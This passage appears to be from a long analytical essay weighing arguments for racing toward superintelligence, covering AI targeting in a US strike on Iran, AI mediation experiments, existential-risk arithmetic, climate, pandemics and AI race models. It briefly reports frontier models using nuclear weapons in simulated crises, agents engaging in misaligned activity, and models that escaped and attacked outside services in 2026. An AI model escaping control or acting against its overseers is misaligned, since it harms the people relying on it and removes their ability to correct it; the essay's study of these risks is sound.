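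The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026), the mission concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". By 26 November the Pentagon had still not published its investigation.

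How much AI contributed is still in dispute. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended attacking it. They said some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. A former senior defence official had cautioned the Post against blaming Maven, because the United States had been compiling Iranian targets for decades and the site was probably already on a list. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

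These accounts are compatible. An old error could have entered Maven and come out as a recommendation that a human did not question. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's targeting software contained alerts. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not on whether a human or a machine decides.

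In this war AI evidently sped up the production of targets much more than the checking of them. AI could also have helped with checking. A program that compared old records with recent satellite images might have detected the wall and the play area, as might an analyst using Google Earth. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). More capable AI would not change the problem Lewis describes, which is that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

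An earlier US campaign, in Somalia, gives no reason to think that AI makes force more restrained by default. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's algorithms reduced civilian harm there after the US military introduced them in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, but this is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, since the military keeps secret which strikes used the software and Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

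Speed has not brought a settlement with Iran either. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is evidence against expecting better targeting to bring peace, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might be able to disarm an enemy altogether.

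### Peace through prosperity

If AI made everyone comfortable, people might have less reason to fight. This argument depends on poverty being a major cause of war, on AI's wealth reaching the people who might otherwise take up arms, and on that wealth not giving them something new to fight over. Amodei describes the link between economic development and peace as a very loose trend. In his "dream scenario", poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, partly because AI advises their finance ministries.

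The evidence linking poverty to war is strongest for civil wars. James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that a country with $1,000 less income per person had, on average, 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. War also makes countries poorer, so this link does not prove that poverty causes war. In 2004, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti tried to separate cause from effect by studying African economies in years of poor rainfall, which war does not cause. They found that a five-percentage-point fall in economic growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by half, though later researchers disputed their method.

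The source of the income matters too. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) studied the civil conflict in Colombia. When coffee prices fell, violence rose in the districts that grew coffee, probably because labourers earned less and had less to lose by joining an armed group. When oil prices rose, violence also rose in the districts that produced oil, because there was more to steal. Coffee employs far more people than oil does, so if AI does most of the work, its income will be more like oil's. Rebels could fight for control of the government that taxes the data centres, even if they could hardly run a stolen one themselves.

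Trade also has mixed effects on peace. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found in "Make Trade Not War?" (2008) that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade heavily with each other, but more likely if they trade heavily with other countries, because each then depends less on the other. AI could weaken this restraint by letting countries make what they now import. Close trading partners can also go to war, as Britain and Germany did in 1914. Rich countries can still fight over territory, status or security, and they can afford more weapons.

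Prosperity would therefore probably prevent some civil wars if it reached poor people, preferably along with jobs, but growth in total output alone would not be enough.

### Peace through agreement

In Fearon's example, there was usually a way to divide the disputed good that both states preferred to war. States may still fail to find it because each exaggerates its strength, or reject it because neither can check that the other will comply. AI could help by mediating, forecasting or verifying compliance.

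The best-known experiment on mediation is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that free discussion among equals can produce agreement. Small groups of British people, typically of five, considered political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It worked as follows:

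1. Each participant wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system chose a winner from the combined rankings, much as in an election.
4. Participants criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised version.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to minority objections instead of just repeating the majority view. An online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

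The human mediators, however, were ordinary participants, not professionals, and 56% is only a modest preference. The participants were not enemies and gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. The experiment shows that AI can find words that people with different views will accept, which is a useful part of a mediator's job, but ending a war requires much more.

Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) tried similar methods during a war. Between April and July 2024, 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in online dialogues in which AI helped draft joint statements. The statements, which included demands to world leaders, won at least 84% agreement on each side. That is impressive so soon after the attacks of October 2023, but the participants already worked for peace, and they did not include the armed groups and governments that would have to consent to a settlement.

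AI systems that represent governments may be less conciliatory. In 2026, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three frontier models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of them. A model playing a leader in a game may behave differently from one that advises a real leader. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a system that mediates well would also advise one side cautiously.

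Forecasts could help mediators decide where to go before fighting starts. Existing models predict fairly well that violence will continue where it has recently occurred, but they are much worse at predicting new wars in peaceful countries, where warnings would help most. A forecast could also give a government a reason to attack by showing that its rival will soon be stronger.

AI tools that could help inspectors verify a treaty have a similar drawback, because an air force could also use them to choose targets. In 2017, for example, Richard Marcum and colleagues used AI to find Chinese missile sites in satellite images covering about 90,000 square kilometres. It cut an analyst's search from 60 hours to 42 minutes, with similar accuracy.

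These tools help only leaders who want an agreement. Some leaders benefit from continuing a war, and a side that distrusts the company or country behind a mediating system may reject its proposals even if they are fair. For leaders who do want to negotiate, much of the help is already available or needs only modest improvements. The Habermas Machine, for example, ran on a version of Chinchilla, a model DeepMind introduced in 2022. This route to peace therefore gives little reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

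## Protection from climate change, pandemics and other dangers

Some advocates of faster AI development see advanced AI as a safety measure. People already face nuclear weapons, a warming climate and the possibility of engineered diseases, and technologies not yet invented may bring worse dangers. Bostrom writes that aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and advise on the likely consequences of major decisions. He sees risk in developing superintelligence, but also in doing without it, because people would remain exposed to these other dangers, which he expects to grow.

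Caution about AI has dangers of its own. How much speed this justifies depends on how large dangers such as climate change and pandemics are, and on how much of them AI would remove.

### Background risk and transition risk

Background risk, such as the risk of an asteroid impact or nuclear war, accumulates the longer people wait. Transition risk comes from making a change, and humanity faces it once. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which used the terms state risk and step risk. Waiting always adds background risk, but it reduces transition risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

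Suppose that background existential risk is 0.1% a year and that aligned superintelligence would end it. Over ten years the risk comes to

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%

so superintelligence that arrives ten years sooner avoids about one percentage point of risk. If the hurry adds half a point to transition risk, humanity is more likely to survive. If it adds two points, humanity is less likely to survive, and the speed-up is a loss. As with the medical threshold, the exact figure is slightly lower because the transition may fail: 0.9 points if the slower schedule carries a transition risk of 10%.

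By the same arithmetic, getting this protection a year sooner justifies only 0.1 points of added risk, compared with 0.76 for ending all deaths a year sooner. So for someone who counts only people now alive, protection from other catastrophes adds about an eighth to the medical case for speed. It matters much more on the impersonal view, because preventing extinction is one of the few benefits large enough to weigh against the risk of causing it.

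The yearly risk of human extinction is poorly known, and only the natural part of it has a long record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred from how long the genus *Homo* has survived that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. Most of the dangers that people have created are less than a century old, so their record is little help in estimating the risk they pose.

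We have only judgements of how likely those dangers are. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, 2020). He gave nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020). Excluding AI risk, his total is about 7.4% a century. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 1%. Both figures include extinction caused by AI, so they are too high as estimates of background risk. The 0.1% in the example is the rate that the economist Nicholas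 Stern assumed in his 2007 review of climate change.

| Basis for the estimate | Background risk per year | Risk avoided by arriving ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only | below 0.0001% | 0.001 points |
| Nuclear war and climate change (Ord) | 0.002% | 0.02 points |
| All causes including AI (superforecasters) | 0.013% | 0.13 points |
| All causes except AI (Ord) | 0.08% | 0.8 points |
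| Stern's assumption | 0.1% | 1.0 points |
| Ten times Stern's assumption | 1% | 9.6 points |

Specialists disagree just as widely about individual dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that one research team judged extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while Ord put the chance as high as 1 in 30. Ord, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, said he meant his numbers only to show the right order of magnitude.

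Even so, none of these estimates would justify adding more than about one percentage point of transition risk to get superintelligence ten years sooner. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, so a ten-year speed-up that raised it to 11% would do more harm than good. Bostrom reasoned similarly in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware because he considered the risks of waiting low compared with the risk from AI. The argument for speed would be strong if background risk were near 1% a year, but someone would have to show that it is. The gain from speed would also shrink if superintelligence removed only some of the danger, as it might if governments ignored its advice.

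### How faster growth could make the world safer

Economists have a more general version of the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually makes civilisation more likely to survive, even if new technologies are dangerous. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, so faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level.

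For example, suppose technology must pass through two stages before the world becomes safe, the first with a risk of 0.1% a year and the second with 0.2%. If each stage lasts 50 years, the risks add up to 15%, and the chance of surviving both is about 86%. At double the speed, each stage lasts 25 years, the risks add up to 7.5%, and the chance of survival is about 93%. People living through the faster version would see the yearly risk double 25 years earlier. They might well conclude that progress was making the world more dangerous, although the faster pace had halved the total risk.

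The result depends on the world eventually becoming safe. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. Stopping does not help in this model either, because even a constant risk of 0.1% a year eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower there, but people would relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and with enough repetitions one of them would go wrong.

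They expect safety because rich societies will pay for it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption to reduce risk. The yearly risk then rises, peaks and falls, in what the paper calls an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. Long-run survival is possible in the model only if Jones's γ, the speed at which extra consumption loses value, is above 1.

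In the paper's main simulation, γ is 1.5, and the risk is 0.1% a year today and rises for about 25 years before it falls. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead today raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. An added transition risk of about 1.1% would cancel that gain, so the full model gives nearly the same answer as the simple sum.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The model speeds up all technology equally, both vaccines and the tools for engineering pathogens. But a race to build frontier AI speeds up one technology, while laws, treaties and perhaps safety research advance at their own pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk stays finite and humanity may survive, but if technology speeds up and the policies do not,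 the total risk grows without limit and survival becomes impossible.

The model also assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. Growth makes the world safer largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper does not support Andreessen's manifesto, so anyone who wants both faster AI and fewer rules needs another argument. Real governments may not respond so well. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, one commenter pointed out that countries, however rich, buy dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, which seems true of the great powers today.

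### When the danger comes from developing the technology

The conclusion changes if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from living with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly risk as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If safety policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ and halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1).

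| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on total risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by 29% |
| 1 | no change |
| 1.5 | rises by 41% |

When ζ is 1, each discovery carries a fixed risk no matter how quickly the next one follows, as Jones assumes in his model of AI. When ζ is above 1, discoveries are more dangerous in quick succession, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before making the next. Critics of a fast schedule for AI believe something like this.

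A good policy response can make faster progress safer, because one precaution may cover several experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases works no matter how many laboratories handle viruses. But each laboratory also needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula overstates the benefit of shared precautions.

In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero, though a positive rate can still be slow. Stopping completely would be safest if all the danger came from new discoveries, but some dangerous technologies already exist. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, took the finding to mean that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But according to a passage 2PM quotes from the paper, faster growth raises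 transition risk if experiments become disproportionately more dangerous at speed.

AI creates both kinds of danger. Gan counts one hazard for every month that a model is in use and another for each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down adds months of use, but it changes the hazard of each advance only if safety research makes the next model less dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) observes that the question of which effect is larger is one of fact, not preference. Economic growth in general may therefore make humanity safer while a faster race to superintelligence makes it less safe.

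### Climate change

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the best-known version of the climate argument in October 2024. At a conference held by a think tank he funds, he said that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers* quotes his conclusion: "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

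In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Emissions from data centres' electricity use are still fairly small. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia put them at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to as much as 500 million in 2035 if AI spreads rapidly. In its main forecast, the IEA expects data centres to account for less than 1.5% of energy emissions over the period.

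*The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings* reports the agency's estimate that existing AI applications, if widely used, could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes by 2035, nearly five times the emissions it projects for data centres. But that is only about 5% of energy emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), and far less than the world needs to cut.

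A little over a fifth of those savings would offset the data centres' projected emissions, or a little over a third if those emissions reached 500 million tonnes. But IEA's *AI and climate change* finds "no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption of these tools, and warns that their total effect could be marginal. Companies lack data and skilled staff, and changes in behaviour could cancel out some savings, for example if people switched from buses and trains to driverless cars. In 2026, Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reported that a newer IEA study had found use of the tools lagging behind the growth in data centres' demand for power. Elsayed-Ali (2025) points out that Google's emissions have risen by 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020, largely because of data centres.

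The expected savings come from existing programs that adjust heating and cooling, predict the output of wind and solar farms, or detect methane leaks. Building owners and grid operators can install them without waiting for AGI. The IEA's figures therefore support using narrow AI more widely, but not speeding up frontier AI development.

Schmidt could reply that he is counting on future systems, which might invent much better batteries or reactors. The IEA's estimate leaves such inventions out, so it does not refute him. But people would still have to build the reactors and power lines, and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the world would be hotter if these inventions came late. He also presents too few options, since governments could require data centres to run on clean power without capping what AI can do. Schmidt (2026), in *Eric Schmidt*, himself argued that big technology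 companies should supply their own electricity, though he was answering a complaint about household bills. He now chairs Bolt, which develops data centres.

As a threat to human survival, climate change justifies very little added risk from AI. Ord estimates that threat at 1 in 1,000 for the century, so a ten-year speed-up would justify 0.01 percentage points of added risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that some researchers consider the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", but even ten times Ord's estimate would justify only 0.1 percentage points. The droughts, floods and famines that climate scientists expect are a stronger reason to act, and should be counted with disease and poverty among the harms of delay.

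### Pandemics

Engineered pandemics make up nearly half of Ord's background risk, so they matter far more to this argument than climate change does. AI can help both people trying to stop a pandemic and people trying to start one.

Kyle Swanson and colleagues reported in *Nature* in July 2025 that a team of AI agents had designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Two showed improved binding to recent variants in laboratory tests. Such work is useful, but design is rarely the slowest step. Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing and manufacture took most of that year.

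Some people fear that AI will also help attackers by giving many more people the skills of a virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this would make it easier to cause a catastrophe deliberately. In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues tested models on practical problems from virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

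Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the people with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and today's models are more than a year newer than those in the trial.

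In a Forecasting Research Institute survey cited by Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI reached a certain level of skill in virology. With restrictions on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Over ten years, these rates amount to about a 3% chance without the AI, 14% with it, and 4% with both the AI and the safeguards. The estimates are guesses about something that has hardly any precedent, and such an epidemic would be very far from causing human extinction.

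In another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, but 12% assuming practical, cost-effective precautions.

AI can help people both evade DNA screening and improve it. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could disguise the genetic sequences of dangerous proteins well enough to get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They worked with the suppliers on a patch, and the patched software caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to produce working proteins. The researchers found the weakness before attackers did because they looked for it, and fixing it did not require superintelligence.

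If AI has already raised the danger from pandemics, an advocate of speed can argue that stopping now would leave the world stuck at a dangerous stage, and that it would be better to hurry on to systems that can protect everyone. This applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument to biology, and it works only if more capable AI helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders have more money, and developers can give them new models first. But an attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders may have to vaccinate billions of people.

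Governments can also lower background risk without any new AI. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Such a halt, like DNA screening, removes part of the danger that superintelligence is supposed to save people from, and so weakens the case for hurrying to build it.

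## The argument that a rival will get there first

The arguments for speed so far hold only if the benefits outweigh the added danger. The presence of a rival seems to make that comparison unnecessary. If a less careful or less democratic developer is going to build superintelligence anyway, a country that slows down gives up the benefits and still faces the danger. The added danger Δ in the inequality *p* × *B* > Δ × *L* is then zero or negative, so even a modest goal is reason enough to hurry.

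In a hypothetical example, a careful country has an 80% chance of arriving first. Its system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and its rival's would carry a 20% risk, so the total risk is 8%. If the country slows down alone, its system's risk falls to 2%, but its chance of arriving first falls to 40%, and the total risk rises to 12.8%. If both slow down, the country keeps its 80% chance, its system's risk still falls to 2%, the rival's falls to perhaps 10%, and the total risk is 3.6%.

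The argument for speed depends on four premises:

1. The rival is close behind.
2. The rival would not slow down if the leader did.
3. The rival would build AI less carefully or use it worse.
4. Whoever arrives first gains lasting control.

The argument also works better for protecting democracy than for curing disease, because a cancer drug discovered in Shanghai would cure patients in Chicago too, if China sold it. The people who make the argument usually talk about freedom and security. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, marked Trump's second inauguration with a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war". Both men stood to profit from a race, though they could still be right.

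### How competition makes teams give up safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between *n* teams:

1. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by giving up safety.
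4. The winner's AI succeeds with chance *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams both start with safety at 0.8, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts safety, and the other team has the same incentive. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team still wins half the time.

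In general, teams without this knowledge choose *s* = µ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
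| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them and, surprisingly, when they know each other's capabilities. With that knowledge, the most capable team always wins, but it has to give up enough safety to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance.

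Two premises of the rival argument therefore also describe what makes a race dangerous. A close rival leaves the leader little room for caution, and the belief that the rival would use AI terribly is a form of enmity. In the first column, persuading two moderately hostile teams that defeat would be as bad as a disaster raises the risk from zero to 50%. The percentages mean little, because nobody can measure µ or *e* for real companies. In the model, each team also chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can slow down and wait to see whether the other follows.

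### What the models of 2026 add

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational, because a firm that values winning at −1 and a rival's win at −3 would rather win. A company's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that it thinks AGI is worth the risk.

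Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI in this model, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help, but only under some conditions.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study whether firms can stop. They begin with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

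In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, not from using existing technology, so a firm that stops keeps its profits. Early on, when the danger is small, each firm keeps going regardless of what the other does. Later, each would like to stop if the other stops.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends without a treaty. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still, but carries a 1% risk of disaster. The firm continues. Once the extra profit has fallen to 2% and the risk has risen to 2%, the firm would stop even if its rival stood still. Either firm can therefore stop at that point, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. By then, competition may have carried both firms well past the point where a monopolist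 would have stopped, and each firm considers only its own profits, not other people's lives.

This result depends on fast detection and trust. If news of a stop travels too slowly, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. With moderate trust, better monitoring can do harm at first, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

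The two models' findings about information are compatible. Knowing how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous, while knowing that the rival has stopped usually makes it safer. Ideally, inspectors should reveal whether a rival has stopped without revealing too much about how capable it is.

### How close China is

In an interview in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic estimates that American frontier models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks the lead would be about 18 months if Chinese developers could not distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so his second figure deserves more suspicion than the first.

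The gap in computing power is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States an advantage of about nine to one. An analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder puts the total computing capacity of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories keep up partly by making their models more efficient, as Brookings notes, and partly by using smuggled chips and foreign data centres, according to Anthropic. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many or sell them widely.

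So a rival is close in the quality of its best models, but not in its capacity to run them in large numbers. Which matters more depends on what people fear. One very capable model could be enough for a devastating cyberattack, but replacing millions of workers or directing an army of drones takes a great many chips.

### Whether China would slow down too

China initially rejected the calls for pacing. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy, and thinks the position may well change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

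The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had offered China equal restraint. Amodei wanted the United States to seek coordination while keeping its controls on chip exports, which would have left China behind. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls the belief that China would keep racing if America slowed down "complete BS". He is too confident after September, but the belief he rejects is no better supported.

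China might also slow down without choosing to. If distillation explains the difference between Chhabra's two figures, copying saves Chinese developers 9 to 12 months, and they would have less to copy if American companies released new capabilities more slowly. *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models, but calls the idea speculation for now.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei (2026) applauds this in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline carries only what each side chooses to report and can't confirm that a training run has stopped, so it doesn't provide the fast detection needed by the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe. It could still help, because an honest report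 of a serious accident would add to common knowledge of the global risks. A model from RAND suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination rests on that knowledge.

Some of the possible rivals are American. Leicht points out that if one large American developer refused to slow down, almost as much risk would remain as before, and Meta and Nvidia have opposed a coordinated slowdown.

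### How far a lead lets democracies slow

Amodei accepts the rival argument but sets a limit on it. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, those projects could pull ahead.

Suppose American companies have a nine-month lead and halve their speed while China continues at its old pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after 18 months. By then American companies are nine months behind where they would have been at full speed. Slowing down more gently would make the lead last longer, but the total delay by the time China caught up would still be nine months.

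A lead of six to nine months is less time than Amodei wants. In the same essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Getting even one year would require stopping distillation, tightening the export controls or persuading China to slow down as well. His plan includes coordination with China and keeping the export controls, and on these numbers they are essential to it.

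Parrack thinks the United States can do more for safety, because its lasting advantage is its computing power rather than a research lead of a few months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. It could therefore match Chinese research with part of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies.

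The same chips cannot do research and defend the country at once, so counting them for both purposes would be double counting. Parrack also notes that China could pool its laboratories' chips while American companies keep theirs apart, and that the export controls might fail. His point about theft is harder to answer. If a foreign state can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the American lead can disappear suddenly, however fast the companies work. Time spent securing the laboratories might then preserve more of the lead than the same time spent on research.

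He also doubts that rushing is always faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

### What arriving first would be worth

Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would be dangerous because Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and because China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided those risks. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the summer of 2026, when the models that escaped and attacked outside services were American. The second is stronger, since courts, newspapers and elections restrain an authoritarian government less. But this difference matters only if somebody controls the AI. Bauschard criticizes Amodei for warning that AI could escape human control, then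 treating the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China.

Whether the winner would keep control depends on what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that reaching some level of AI first may not provide such a lead. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The country behind could also copy or steal the leading model, or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

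History gives little support to the idea that AI would bring quick dominance. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* describes how electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes Washington's belief that the United States could lock in its advantage as hubris.

Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to expect this time to be different. If AI systems rapidly build better ones, a six-month lead could become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid improvement would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. The argument about rivals holds only if progress is fast enough to make a short lead decisive but orderly enough for the leader to keep control. That is possible, but in a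 narrower range of cases than advocates usually admit.

### The case against racing

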